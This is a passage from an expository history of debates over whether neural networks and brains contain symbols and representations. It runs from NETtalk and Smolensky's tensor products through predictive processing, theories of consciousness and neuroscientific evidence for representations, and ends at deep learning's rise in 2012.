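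Nothing in the network's design ensured that learning "Colin has father James" would also enable it to produce "James has son Colin". Hinton also considered backpropagation quite unlike anything known to occur in the brain, so his result shows what a network of simple units can learn but doesn't show how people learn about their relatives.

### NETtalk

The NETtalk network learned to pronounce English, a harder task with many exceptions. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave it a window of seven letters and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. After 50 passes through 1,024 words spoken by a child of six or seven, it got 95 per cent of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same child, without further training, it got 78 per cent right.

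A larger version with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent accuracy on the thousand most common English words. A version with no hidden units reached only 82 per cent, so the hidden units improved accuracy. Memorisation cannot explain most of this accuracy. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the standard network's weights held about 80,000 bits of information, whereas the full 20,012-word dictionary took nearly two million. Performance barely fell when they changed every weight at random by up to 0.5, even though the average weight was 0.8.

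Sejnowski and Rosenberg's cluster analysis found the same division into vowels and consonants in three networks with completely different weights. Within the vowels the patterns grouped mainly by letter, and within the consonants more by similarity of sound. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* used factor analysis alongside clustering and found the same main division. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could say what a few single units did (one responded only to vowels), but they could not find units with the same function in different networks. They suggested that in the cortex, too, researchers should look for constant features in groups of cells rather than in single neurons.

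The recurring clusters are good evidence that the hidden layer's organisation did not depend on the accidents of training. But the researchers did not replace the pattern for one sound with the pattern for another to see whether the pronunciation changed to match. They spread random damage over all the weights at once, which showed that no single connection was essential but not what any particular pattern did.

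### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought results like these missed the point, because a symbol system needs more than representations. They called a model "Classical" if it met two conditions. First, its complex representations have simpler ones as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to that arrangement. For example, a rule that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into "P" works whether P is a single letter or a long formula.

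They illustrated the difference with two tiny machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape with "A and B" written on it, and it copies out the part before the "and". The connectionist machine has a unit labelled "A and B" that excites another unit labelled "A". Both machines give the right answer, but the "A and B" unit does not contain the "A" unit. The word "and" occurs only in a label the modeller wrote on the diagram, and the machine would run the same way with any other labels.

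Fodor and Pylyshyn count a pattern as structured only if its parts have meanings of their own. A distributed representation does not necessarily meet this condition. NETtalk's pattern for the hard "c" consists of 80 numbers, but a pattern with many numbers can still be a single unstructured item.

Their main argument for Classical models, set out step by step, runs as follows:

1. To think a thought is to be in a representational state. Connectionists agree.
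2. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts are built from the same parts, arranged differently.
4. The representations in connectionist networks stand only in causal relations to each other and have no such parts.
5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts.

To support the claim that thought is systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a speaker of English with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the corresponding thought, native speakers' thoughts must be systematic too. Vocabulary is not systematic in this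 way, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that animal thought was also systematic, which is harder to check because animals can't report their thoughts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred shared parts from systematicity as the best explanation, saying that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". But symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity. Their derivation for English assumes a grammar in which "John" and "the girl" belong to the same category and can fill the same positions. A programmer could write a symbol system in which "John" may only come first, and it would have parts and rules but no systematicity. The Classical theory therefore explains why thought is systematic only with a further assumption about the rules, and a connectionist can ask to make a similar assumption about how networks are wired or trained.

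Some connectionists rejected the claim that their representations have no parts. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many attempts to build structured representations into networks and said that structure could not be the real point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already answered this. They accepted that a network can implement a Classical system, just as a computer's circuits do, but held that the theory of thought would then still be Classical and connectionists would only have described the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma. Connectionists must explain systematicity to have an adequate theory of cognition, but if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they have not offered an alternative to it.

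### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, looked for a position between the two sides. He started this work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn and set out the mathematics in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

The difficulty is to represent who does what. Suppose that two units represent people, with the pattern (1, 2) for John and (3, 1) for Mary. If a network represents "John loves Mary" by adding the two patterns, it gets (4, 3), which is also what it gets for "Mary loves John". NETtalk avoids this kind of confusion by giving each of the seven positions in its window its own set of letter units, so a "c" in the fourth position activates a different unit from a "c" in the third. These sets represent neither letters nor positions as patterns spread over many units. Smolensky compared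 them to the registers of a computer and did not think they belonged in a connectionist model.

His solution represents the role by a pattern as well. To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. The result is called the tensor product of the two. With two numbers in each pattern there are four products, so four units are needed:

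- unit *a* holds the first person number times the first role number
- unit *b* holds the first person number times the second role number
- unit *c* holds the second person number times the first role number
- unit *d* holds the second person number times the second role number

If the pattern for the lover is (1, 0) and the pattern for the loved is (0, 1), this reproduces the registers. John as lover gives (1, 0, 2, 0), Mary as loved gives (0, 3, 0, 1), and "John loves Mary" is their sum, (1, 3, 2, 1). Units *a* and *c* hold the lover, and *b* and *d* hold the loved.

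We can rotate the role patterns so that the lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved is (−0.8, 0.6). They are still at right angles and have length 1, but both numbers in each pattern are now nonzero.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as loved | −2.4 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| "John loves Mary" (the sum of the rows above) | −1.8 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
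| "Mary loves John" | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

No unit stands for John, Mary, the lover or the loved any more. Each of the four activations depends on both people and both roles. Yet the thought is still fully recoverable. To find the lover, multiply *a* and *b* by the lover's numbers and add, and then do the same with *c* and *d*:

- 0.6 × (−1.8) + 0.8 × 2.6 = 1
- 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2

The answer is (1, 2), which is John. Using the loved pattern in the same way gives (3, 1), which is Mary.

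This simple method of recovery works because the role patterns are at right angles. Penn notes in *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that recovery also works under a weaker condition, that the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Three patterns of only two numbers each can't meet this condition, so a network that also had to bind "loves" to a role of its own would need longer role patterns. A network with too few units would begin to mix up its fillers. Smolensky saw this gradual failure as an advantage, since a fixed network can take in structures of any size and only becomes less accurate. His method also allows a whole thought to fill a role in a larger one. To represent that Anna believes that John loves Mary, the network can bind the four-number pattern to the role of what Anna believes,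 which gives eight numbers.

### Which symbol criteria survive

The pattern for John stands for one thing, although the modeller assigned that meaning. Unlike Hinton's patterns, it also keeps its content in new combinations. The four-number patterns for John as lover and John as loved differ, but the recovery step gives (1, 2) for both.

Rules can operate on the form of the pattern too. For example, one fixed set of weights turns any thought of the form "X loves Y" into "Y loves X". The new *a* is −0.96 times the old *a* minus 0.28 times the old *b*, and the new *b* is −0.28 times the old *a* plus 0.96 times the old *b*. The same weights apply to *c* and *d*. Applied to the table's row for "John loves Mary", they give exactly the row for "Mary loves John". They work for any other couple because they depend only on the role patterns, and the network never extracts either person.

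It is doubtful that the network meets the separability criterion. No single part of it holds John in the way that cell 7 of a tape can hold a symbol, but the network's state is a sum, and John's contribution is one of its terms. In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that being a term in the sum is not enough. When a machine writes "John loves Mary" on a tape, the word "John" is physically there and can affect what happens next. In Smolensky's network, unit *a* has an activation of −1.8, which is the sum of 0.6 and −2.4 but does not contain those numbers in the way the sentence contains its words. Fodor and McLaughlin held that the separate contributions cannot cause anything, because they are not actually there.

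This objection is weaker than it looks, because John's pattern makes a definite difference to the next layer even though no unit holds it. The connections just multiply and add, so the input that the four units send to the next layer is the sum of what John's pattern and Mary's pattern would each send alone. Replacing John with somebody else changes that input by exactly the difference between what John's pattern and the new person's pattern would send.

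A harder problem is that the same four numbers can be split in other ways. With the unrotated roles, (−1.8, 2.6, 0.4, 2.2) would mean that somebody with the pattern (−1.8, 0.4) loves somebody with the pattern (2.6, 2.2). The numbers don't favour either reading, so only the way the rest of the network uses the pattern could make one of them correct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the related assumption that each of today's networks has one true decomposition into parts.

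Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic. They pointed out that someone could still wire a network that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". However, someone could also write a symbol system with the same defect.

Smolensky thought that the information a network processes often has a useful symbolic description, but he did not claim that his networks had the symbols Fodor wanted. In his view, the processing consists mostly of many weak constraints acting in parallel rather than rules applied step by step, and rules describe the outcome only approximately. He warned that a network which merely implemented a symbolic program would be faster than the program and would tolerate faulty hardware better, but would be just as brittle.

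### Are there separate beliefs in a network?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990) asked about beliefs rather than symbols in general. They argued that in everyday explanations, each belief is a separate state with its own effects. Suppose Alice believes that she can send e-mail from her office and that her research assistant is there. Either belief could explain why she goes there, but it makes sense to say that on a particular occasion she went only because of the e-mail.

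They then trained a small network to classify sixteen propositions as true or false, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, with four hidden units and one output unit that gave a high value for "true" and a low one for "false". The network learned all sixteen propositions. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs", and its weights differed from the first network's throughout.

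Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that neither network contains a separate state that is the belief that dogs have fur. Every weight helps to store many propositions, so it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works the same way, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them, but they did not claim to know that it does.

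Andy Clark replied that they had looked for beliefs at the wrong level. Cluster analysis shows that NETtalk's networks group letters and sounds in nearly the same way, although they also seem to have nothing in common when compared weight by weight. A psychologist could therefore say that two networks, or two people, are in the same state because their activations fall into the same cluster, even if their weights are completely different.

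Clark's reply shows that networks with different weights can share an organisation, but not that they have separate beliefs. A cluster describes activations, which last only while the network is processing an input, whereas Alice, even when she is asleep, still believes that her assistant is at the office. If a network has stored beliefs, they must be in the weights. Clustering might show that the network treats all the true propositions alike without revealing anything specific to "dogs have fur". A more direct test would be whether any change to the weights can make the network forget this proposition without damaging the others.

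A network could have symbols even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right about beliefs. A belief is a whole proposition, and a network that does not store propositions separately might still use the same pattern for "dogs" whenever it processes a proposition about dogs. Their own network could not settle this, because they had chosen the input code for "dogs" themselves and used it in every proposition about dogs.

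### Three answers

By the mid-1990s, connectionists had built many networks in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. One of the more impressive was David Chalmers's (1990), which learned to turn compressed patterns for active sentences directly into patterns for passive ones, without first unpacking the words. It also worked on sentences outside the transformation network's training set. This was evidence that training, as well as a mathematician's choice of vectors, can produce operations that respond to structure. But *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged that it was generally unclear whether such models met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and *The architecture of cognition* (2014) was a whole volume devoted to rethinking it.

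Part of the difficulty was that the two sides disagreed about what a network had to do. Fodor and Pylyshyn required systematicity to follow from the architecture, whereas most connectionists tried to show that a network could learn it. The networks were also very small. Smolensky complained that the learning procedures and simulators of the time did not seem powerful enough for a network to learn to represent sentences, so he had to design the representations by hand. He added that someone would still have to explain how learned representations worked, and that observing networks had rarely been enough to do that.

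The dispute left three possible answers to whether a trained network contains symbols. The first is that it contains none. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network suggests this answer, although their argument was about beliefs. If this answer is correct, attempts to isolate a reusable pattern for John should fail, or should produce patterns that the rest of the network does not use. The second is that the network implements symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of any network that could explain human thought. In that case, a description in terms of symbols and rules should predict its behaviour completely, apart from things like speed and the effects of damage.

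Smolensky answered that the symbols are approximate. If so, a symbolic description should predict most of what the network does but make regular errors that only the activations would explain. This answer is harder to test than the other two, because almost any mixture of successes and failures might seem to fit it unless its defenders say beforehand which errors to expect. Researchers gave all three answers again in the 2020s, when they began to look for symbol-like mechanisms in language models.

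## Whether representations are real and whether experience is made of them (2007 onwards)

Both sides in the dispute over connectionist networks assumed that brains represent things, and neither said much about conscious experience. Two books took up these subjects in 2007. In *Making up the Mind*, Chris Frith argued that people perceive a model made by their brains. In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey, who with Stich and Garon had earlier argued that their networks contained no separate beliefs, asked whether most of the states that scientists call representations really are representations. Frith's book belongs to a debate about the experience claim, and Ramsey's to one about whether the brain contains any representations at all. Without representations, the brain could have neither symbols nor a model to experience.

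### Predictive processing

Frith, Metzinger and Hohwy all rely on predictive processing for the claim that experience is made of representations. The theory is easiest to understand through an example with made-up numbers, in which a driver is following another car.

1. The driver's brain has a model of the scene, according to which the car ahead is 20 metres away.
2. From the model, the brain predicts the signals that the eyes will send next, including the size of the car's image on the retina.
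3. It compares the prediction with the signals that arrive. The image is smaller than predicted and would fit a car 26 metres away. This mismatch is the prediction error.
4. It revises the model to reduce the error. If it treats the old estimate and the new signal as equally reliable, it settles on 23 metres. In fog it might give the signal only a tenth of the weight and settle on 20.6.

The brain repeats this cycle continuously at many levels. Each level sends predictions to the level below and errors to the level above. This reduces the brain's work because only unexpected signals need much processing.

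Nobody has yet confirmed that the brain's wiring works like this. Thomson and Piccinini (2018) note in *Neural Representations Observed* that connections from later visual areas back to earlier ones are common, as the theory requires, but that their exact function is still uncertain.

### Does the driver see the model?

The four steps don't mention experience, so Frith, Metzinger and Hohwy need a further argument to reach the experience claim. In Zahavi's account, it runs roughly as follows. The brain has access only to the effects that things have on the sense organs, not to the things themselves. As Hohwy puts it, nobody can crawl outside their own brain to compare its predictions with the world. The content of experience must therefore come from the brain's model, so whatever we see, hear or touch is a construct inside the brain that we mistake for reality outside it.

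Hohwy applies this even to the perceiver's own body. On his view, the driver's hands on the wheel are hidden causes of sensory signals, just as distant galaxies are. He accepts that his account "entails skepticism". Metzinger is less worried, and says that an external world exists and that knowledge and action connect us to it.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. The driver's brain may need a model to see the red light, but that doesn't mean the driver sees the model. Zahavi notes that people who call perception "indirect" often conflate causal, experiential and epistemic senses of the word. Perception is causally indirect on any theory, since light has to reach the eye and the brain has to process the signal. It doesn't follow that the driver first experiences something else and then infers the red light from it. The model is the vehicle of the representation, and the red light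 ahead is its content. Seeing the light means being in a state with that content, which doesn't require looking at the model.

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, argued in 1915 that nobody could be looking at an inner picture. To see a photograph as a picture of a street, a person first has to see the photograph. If all seeing worked through inner pictures, seeing the inner picture would require another picture, and so on without end. This is a good argument against a little viewer in the head. A neuro-representationalist can reply that nobody views the brain's model and that having the model is the experience. But that reply makes it harder to say that we perceive the model rather than the street.

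The experience claim gets more support from cases in which experience changes while the world stays the same. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other. Most people see the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again. Thomson and Piccinini report that neural activity follows these changes even in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Something in the brain must explain the switch, because nothing outside it has changed. This shows that experience depends on the brain's interpretation, but Clark and other opponents of the experience claim can accept that.

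Thomson and Piccinini also warn against treating neural representations as sufficient for experience. Similar alternations continue in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised animals. People with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision through damage to that area, can still make simple visual discriminations. So a complete list of what the brain represents would not tell us what the person experiences.

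### The brain as part of the model

Zahavi traces the position back to nineteenth-century Germany. The physiologist Johannes Müller held that we perceive only changes in our own nerves. When a knife cuts us, for example, we feel pain and not the knife. His student Hermann von Helmholtz compared sensations to signs. A sign need not resemble its object, any more than a word does, but the same object must always produce the same sign. Helmholtz reasoned that the signs must have causes, and inferred from this that an external world exists.

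Friedrich Albert Lange, a philosopher who at first agreed with Helmholtz, noticed in 1866 that this reasoning also applies to the sense organs. Anatomists know about eyes, nerves and brains by looking at them. If looking provides only signs of something unknown, then the brain on the dissecting table is also just a sign. In the 1880s the physicist Ernst Mach dropped the unknown causes and kept only complexes of sensations, so within a few decades a theory that began with physical nerves had led to a view with no physical world behind experience.

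Frith, Metzinger and Hohwy hold that the brain constructs the world of experience. Zahavi turned Lange's observation into a dilemma for this view, since the brain must either belong to that constructed world or not.

- If it does, they explain how representations arise by appealing to something that is itself a representation, which is circular.
- If it does not, scientists can observe at least one object as it really is. But then its defenders need to explain why brains are an exception when hammers and oranges are not.

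A neuro-representationalist can answer by distinguishing the brain a surgeon sees from the physical brain that constructs experience. The seen brain is part of the surgeon's experience and represents the physical one. The same distinction applies to traffic lights, so the brain is not an exception. The explanation is not circular, because the physical brain explains the seen one. However, this answer relies on the realism claim, so it depends on how anyone could know about the physical brain.

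Zahavi asks the same about physics in general: how can a scientist inside the model know that physics describes what lies outside it? Metzinger says that only electromagnetic radiation exists outside the model. But the physicists who discovered this radiation read their instruments with their eyes, and on Metzinger's account the instruments they saw were constructs too.

Zahavi rejects three answers. The first is that evolution would have eliminated animals whose representations did not match the world. But biologists learned about evolution through perception, so they can't use it to show that perception is trustworthy. The second is that scientists check each other's work. But if all perceived objects are in doubt, so are other scientists. The third is that knowledge of the world is always fallible and rests on inference to the best explanation. He thinks this misses the point, because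 he is asking what entitles these authors to be so confident that physics describes reality.

The third answer is better than Zahavi allows. Bertrand Russell argued in 1940 that people who trust their senses are led to physics, and that physics then shows their trust to have been naive. But people can coherently start from the senses and correct them later, provided that the correction leaves the evidence for physics intact. A physicist has to see where a pointer stands on a dial, but the colour of the dial doesn't matter. So someone who places colours in the brain's model, and thinks that perception gets shapes and positions roughly right, can consistently believe in wavelengths. The objection still works against the more radical view that every perceived object is a construct, because then the pointer and its position are constructs too.

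Frith could avoid the question by giving up the realism claim, since he requires only that the brain's model allow prediction and control. He would then presumably have to hold neuroscience to the same standard, including his own statement that brains make models.

Zahavi prefers Husserl's view that there is only one object. The thing a physicist sees, picks up and weighs is the same thing that has a mass and an electrical resistance. Physics describes it more precisely and doesn't reveal a second object behind it. This removes the problem of getting from the perceived object to the physical one, but Husserl also held that reality is in principle accessible to consciousness. A defender of the realism claim will object that photons would exist even if no conscious being could ever find out about them.

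### Predictive processing without the experience claim

Piekarski (2017) replied to Zahavi's paper, which had appeared online before it was printed. He argued that Hohwy's view is only a conservative version of predictive processing. In the more radical versions that Clark and Nico Orlandi defend, perception and action are closely linked, and the brain's representations serve to engage with the world rather than to depict it. A still more radical version does without representations. Paweł Gładziejewski keeps them but argues that the senses, by receiving input, give us direct access to the world. Piekarski also pointed out that predictive processing owes something to Helmholtz and to the psychologist James Gibson, who thought that animals perceive their surroundings directly. He saw a resemblance to Husserl too, for whom perceiving an object includes anticipating how it will look as one moves.

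These are good reasons to separate predictive processing from the experience claim, but they don't answer the dilemma. Zahavi had already said he was objecting mainly to the representationalist interpretation of the theory, and he took no position on whether the theory requires that interpretation. He had also mentioned Clark's alternative. Someone who accepts the experience claim still has to say what kind of thing the brain is and how we know about it.

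### Pennartz's theory of consciousness

Cyriel Pennartz's theory, Neurorepresentationalism, tries to explain how brains produce consciousness and what consciousness is for. *What is neurorepresentationalism?* lists five hallmarks of conscious experience: it is rich in information from several senses, places the subject in a situation, is unified, stays stable while following events, and is about something. Pennartz proposes that the function of consciousness is to support planned behaviour, which requires a survey of the whole situation. Reflexes and habits don't need consciousness. On this view, a driver might brake at a red light without consciousness but would need it to plan a route around an accident.

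Pennartz does not think predictive processing is enough to explain consciousness, because it leaves open why this kind of neural activity should feel like anything. He suggests that representations at several levels combine into what he calls superinferences, which span many senses and a wide space and correspond to experiences. This may not help, since one can also ask why a superinference should feel like anything.

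In *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019), Pennartz and his co-authors write that groups of brain areas give the brain's world model "a symbolic expression". They seem to mean only that the neural activity differs in kind from what it represents, not that the brain computes with symbols. Their example is that the brain can produce an experience of exploding fireworks without exploding.

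They propose six indicators for judging whether an animal or a machine is conscious:

- goal-directed behaviour and learning based on a model
- a physical basis for combining the senses
- performance on perceptual tests, including judgements about one's own perception
- memory for particular episodes
- susceptibility to illusions and to images that can be seen in two ways
- certain kinds of visual and spatial behaviour

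No single indicator is decisive, and the scores add up to a graded judgement, somewhat like the scale doctors use for unresponsive patients. Pennartz and his co-authors concluded that the indicators did not yet point to consciousness in the machines of 2019, including deep networks and agile robots. They recommended studying machines over time and across many behaviours instead of relying on a short conversation. In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn are not persuaded by the claim that artificial agents cannot be conscious even in principle.

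### What a representation has to do

In 2007, Ramsey asked what a state does that makes it a representation. He particularly doubted that a state is a representation just because it responds reliably to one thing and then causes another, as the firing of a neuron that responds most strongly to edges does. The firing pin of a gun also moves whenever somebody pulls the trigger and then sets off the cartridge, but nobody would say that it represents the movement of a finger. If the neuron does nothing more than the pin, we can describe it completely as a link in a causal chain.

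Ramsey thought that a map-like structure could count as a representation, because a system can use it in place of what it maps, as a driver can plan a route on a map without leaving home. But he complained that much of neuroscience and connectionism had applied the word "representation" to things more like the firing pin.

Thomson and Piccinini replied that neuroscientists no longer need to posit representations, because they regularly observe and manipulate them. Thomson and Piccinini set three conditions for a sensory representation. The signal must carry information about something outside the system, meaning that it makes some state of the world more probable. A range of similar signals must correspond systematically to a range of similar states of the world. And the system must use the signals to guide its behaviour. To count as motor representations, signals must correspond systematically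 to future movements and cause them.

Their main example is area MT, a region of the primate visual cortex in which nearly all neurons respond to motion. Each neuron responds most strongly to a certain direction, and neurons tuned to similar directions lie close together. When experimenters electrically stimulated one spot while monkeys judged which way something was moving, the monkeys tended to choose the direction to which the neurons there were tuned. Inactivating the area with a chemical made the monkeys much worse at judging motion but no worse at other visual tasks.

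This is stronger evidence than Hubel and Wiesel had for their edge cells. The experimenters changed the activity and saw the predicted change in behaviour, so they know the rest of the brain uses that activity. They can also cause errors, since a stimulated monkey may report upward motion when the motion is downward. The firing pin fails the second condition because it has no range of positions that correspond to different states of the world. However, the metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat seems to meet all three conditions. It bends further as the room gets warmer, and the thermostat uses the bend to switch the boiler off.

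Experiments on memory provide a better answer to Ramsey. In a typical experiment, a monkey sees a spot appear briefly on a screen and, after a delay of 1 to 40 seconds, has to look at where it was. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing during the delay, and which ones fire depends on the spot's position. The spot has gone, so they can't be responding to it in the way the strip responds to the room. They might be preparing the eye movement rather than storing the spot's position, but Thomson and Piccinini say that researchers have devised other versions of the task to separate the two.

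Thomson and Piccinini compare this debate with an old one about whether nerve fibres form a continuous network or belong to separate cells. Researchers settled that question with better stains and the electron microscope, which they could trust without settling the question first. But both sides of the old debate agreed on what a separate cell would look like, whereas Ramsey and his critics can agree about everything that happens in area MT and still disagree about whether it amounts to representation.

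The evidence from MT doesn't support the symbol claim. MT neurons also carry information about depth, so they don't stand for only one thing. Thomson and Piccinini say they are not defending Fodor's language of thought.

### Whether content does any work

In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), the philosopher Frances Egan accepts that brains contain representations but denies that what they represent is part of the scientific explanation. She argues that a computational theory of vision describes a mathematical function that the brain calculates, such as the operation that, according to Marr, early vision uses to find edges. A circuit in the ear that performed the same operation on a different input would fit the same mathematical description, although nobody would say it detected the edges of objects. On Egan's account, "edge" is a gloss that theorists add to show how the calculation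 helps an animal see.

If Egan is right, the symbol claim faces a problem even if the brain has discrete states that combine by rules. A pattern in the driver's visual cortex would be real, but whether it stands for light of a certain wavelength would depend on what the theorist wants to explain, and not only on the brain.

Some philosophers have answered that the content of a map-like representation does affect behaviour. A street map represents streets by how its parts are arranged, so changing the arrangement changes both what the map represents and how likely a traveller is to arrive. If the brain contained such structures, their content would have causes and effects as real as those of any other physical property.

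Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, examines whether it does. Following Gładziejewski, he sets four conditions for a structural representation:

- Its parts correspond one to one to parts of what it represents, and a single relation between its parts matches a single relation between the things they stand for.
- This similarity guides action, so that a closer match makes success more likely.
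- It can still do this when the thing represented is not affecting it.
- The system can detect when it is wrong.

A single neuron fails because its firing has no obvious parts to match with parts of an edge or a face. Maps in the cortex are better candidates. In the strip that receives signals from the skin, for instance, neighbouring neurons mostly serve neighbouring parts of the body. Facchin accepts that this layout looks like a map but argues that the brain doesn't use it as one. If a surgeon could rearrange the neurons while keeping all their connections intact, the neurons would send the same signals and the animal would behave the same way.

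An experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016) comes close to testing this. They gave rats infrared sensors that sent signals to the touch area of the cortex. In some rats the arrangement matched the body map, with the front sensor connected to the region for the head, and in others it was scrambled. The rats with a matching arrangement took less time to learn to find infrared lights, but eventually the others did just as well. Facchin concludes that the resemblance does not guide action, although he notes that the experimenters also changed which sensor sent signals to each neuron.

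Thomson and Piccinini cite the same study for the opposite purpose. If researchers scramble the connections after a rat has learned to use the sensors, the rat becomes disoriented, and they take this as evidence that it relied on the mapping. The two findings are compatible, because a rat can apparently learn any arrangement as long as it stays the same. Helmholtz similarly thought that a sensation need not resemble its object but must be the same for the same object. On this reading, the rat's brain uses the signals to represent directions, but not by resemblance. That favours Thomson and Piccinini on whether there are representations, and Facchin on whether they are maps.

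The place cells of the hippocampus are harder for Facchin to dismiss. The relevant relation is which cells tend to activate which others, and changing it would change behaviour. He objects that these cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so they don't correspond one to one to places. He compares this to a map on which one dot stands for both Paris and Rome. A map can tolerate a few such dots, but in the cortex this kind of ambiguity is normal, and some of it seems useful. As the motor cortex matures after birth, more of its sites come to represent more than one limb, and control of movement improves.

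The comparison with dots may be too strict. Suppose one dot lights up for Paris or Rome and another for Rome or Lyon. Neither stands for a single city, but when both light up, the city is Rome. Distributed representations work this way. Facchin treats patterns across populations of neurons as a separate case, which he also rejects. He shows at least that we cannot infer a one-to-one code from the familiar pictures of cortical maps. Wilder Penfield, who made the human figure famous, called it a cartoon and recommended it only as an aid to memory.

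### Believing in representations without a theory of them

In *Entity realism about Mental Representations*, Bence Nanay tries to show that representations exist without relying on any theory of what they are. He borrows an argument from the philosopher of science Ian Hacking, who said that electrons are real because physicists can spray them. Physicists can use electrons as tools even if their theories about electrons turn out to be wrong. By analogy, Nanay argues, we should believe in a mental representation if changing it directly changes behaviour and if we can't explain the change as non-representational processing of sensory input.

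The second requirement excludes the snow buttercup, whose flower follows the sun. Biologists can explain its movement by the light that falls on it, so they have no reason to say that it represents the sun's position. Nanay argues that people reaching for a matchbox are different. A Swan Vestas matchbox is 25 per cent larger than a Scottish Bluebell one. In an experiment, people opened their hand less for an enlarged copy of the Bluebell box than for a real Swan box of the same size, and more for a shrunken Swan box than for a real Bluebell box. They were apparently combining what they saw with what they remembered about the brand.

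Nanay adds another case because a determined opponent could say that past experience had simply changed how these people react to certain colours and patterns. In this case, somebody looks at a cup, closes their eyes and counts to ten. A friend then says that she has moved the cup 10 centimetres to the left, and the person reaches for the new position fairly successfully. The person must have combined the remembered location with what the friend said, and Nanay sees no way to explain that without representations.

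This case is strong, but it may not persuade the people it is meant for. The philosophers Hutto and Myin deny that basic perception and action involve representations, but accept that language does. They could say that the cup example involves representations only because the friend spoke. Drayson objects that neither Nanay nor Thomson and Piccinini provide the theory-independent manipulation that Hacking's argument needs. To show that an experimenter has changed a representation rather than just neural activity, one has to argue that a representational theory explains the behaviour better than its rivals. That would still be a reason to believe in representations, but only the usual one for believing in a theoretical posit.

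Nanay limits his conclusion to the representations that guide movement, and says it is consistent with there being no beliefs or desires. He also disagrees with Thomson and Piccinini about where representation begins. He thinks the primary visual cortex can misrepresent but the light-sensitive cells in the retina cannot. Thomson and Piccinini accept the common practice of attributing representations to the retina's output cells, which send signals to the brain.

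Other philosophers defend representations by pointing to what they help explain. Richmond defends a realist account of explanations such as the claim that the brain supports navigation by representing spatial properties. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon describe a view on which scientists can infer representations as unseen causes of behaviour, without first finding a neuron whose activity varies with some stimulus. They also report a proposal by Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan to treat representations as "latent structures" that govern how the whole organism responds and that may take many physical forms. If Burnston and Ryan are right, Barlow and others were wrong to look for meaning in single cells.

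### What researchers mean by the word

Thomson and Piccinini say that experimental neuroscientists have reached a consensus that signals meeting the conditions the two set out are representations. Favela and Machery surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers in 2023 and discussed the results in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences”*. The participants read short descriptions of experiments and judged how well "represent" and five other ways of describing the brain's response fitted each one. In one description, recounted on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), a person in a scanner sees pictures of faces and cars alternating with blank slides. The survey participant sees which part of the brain becomes active and a recording of its activity over time.

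The three professions gave similar answers, but the participants were unsure which kinds of brain activity involve representations and preferred causal descriptions of the brain's response to the stimulus. These results are evidence against a consensus on how to use the word "representation". They don't show that brains lack representations, since scientists can be unsure how to apply a term to something real, and short descriptions of experiments leave out much of what a neuroscientist would want to know.

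Favela and Machery consider three ways to respond. Philosophers could define "representation" more precisely, but scientists have mostly ignored their earlier attempts. Researchers could stop using the word, but they would need an alternative that neuroscientists and psychologists accept as widely as they now accept representations. Or they could keep using an imprecise term, as biologists do with "gene". If they do, anyone who claims to have found a representation in a brain or an artificial network needs to say which definition they are using, because the activity in area MT meets Thomson and Piccinini's conditions but fails Facchin's.

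## How deep learning took over the language of representation (2012–2022)

In 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on about a million labelled examples. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to such networks and routinely called the networks' activations representations. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already used the word in the title of their 1986 paper on backpropagation, and Hinton also helped create the 2012 network. But few engineers took part in the philosophers' debate about what a representation is.

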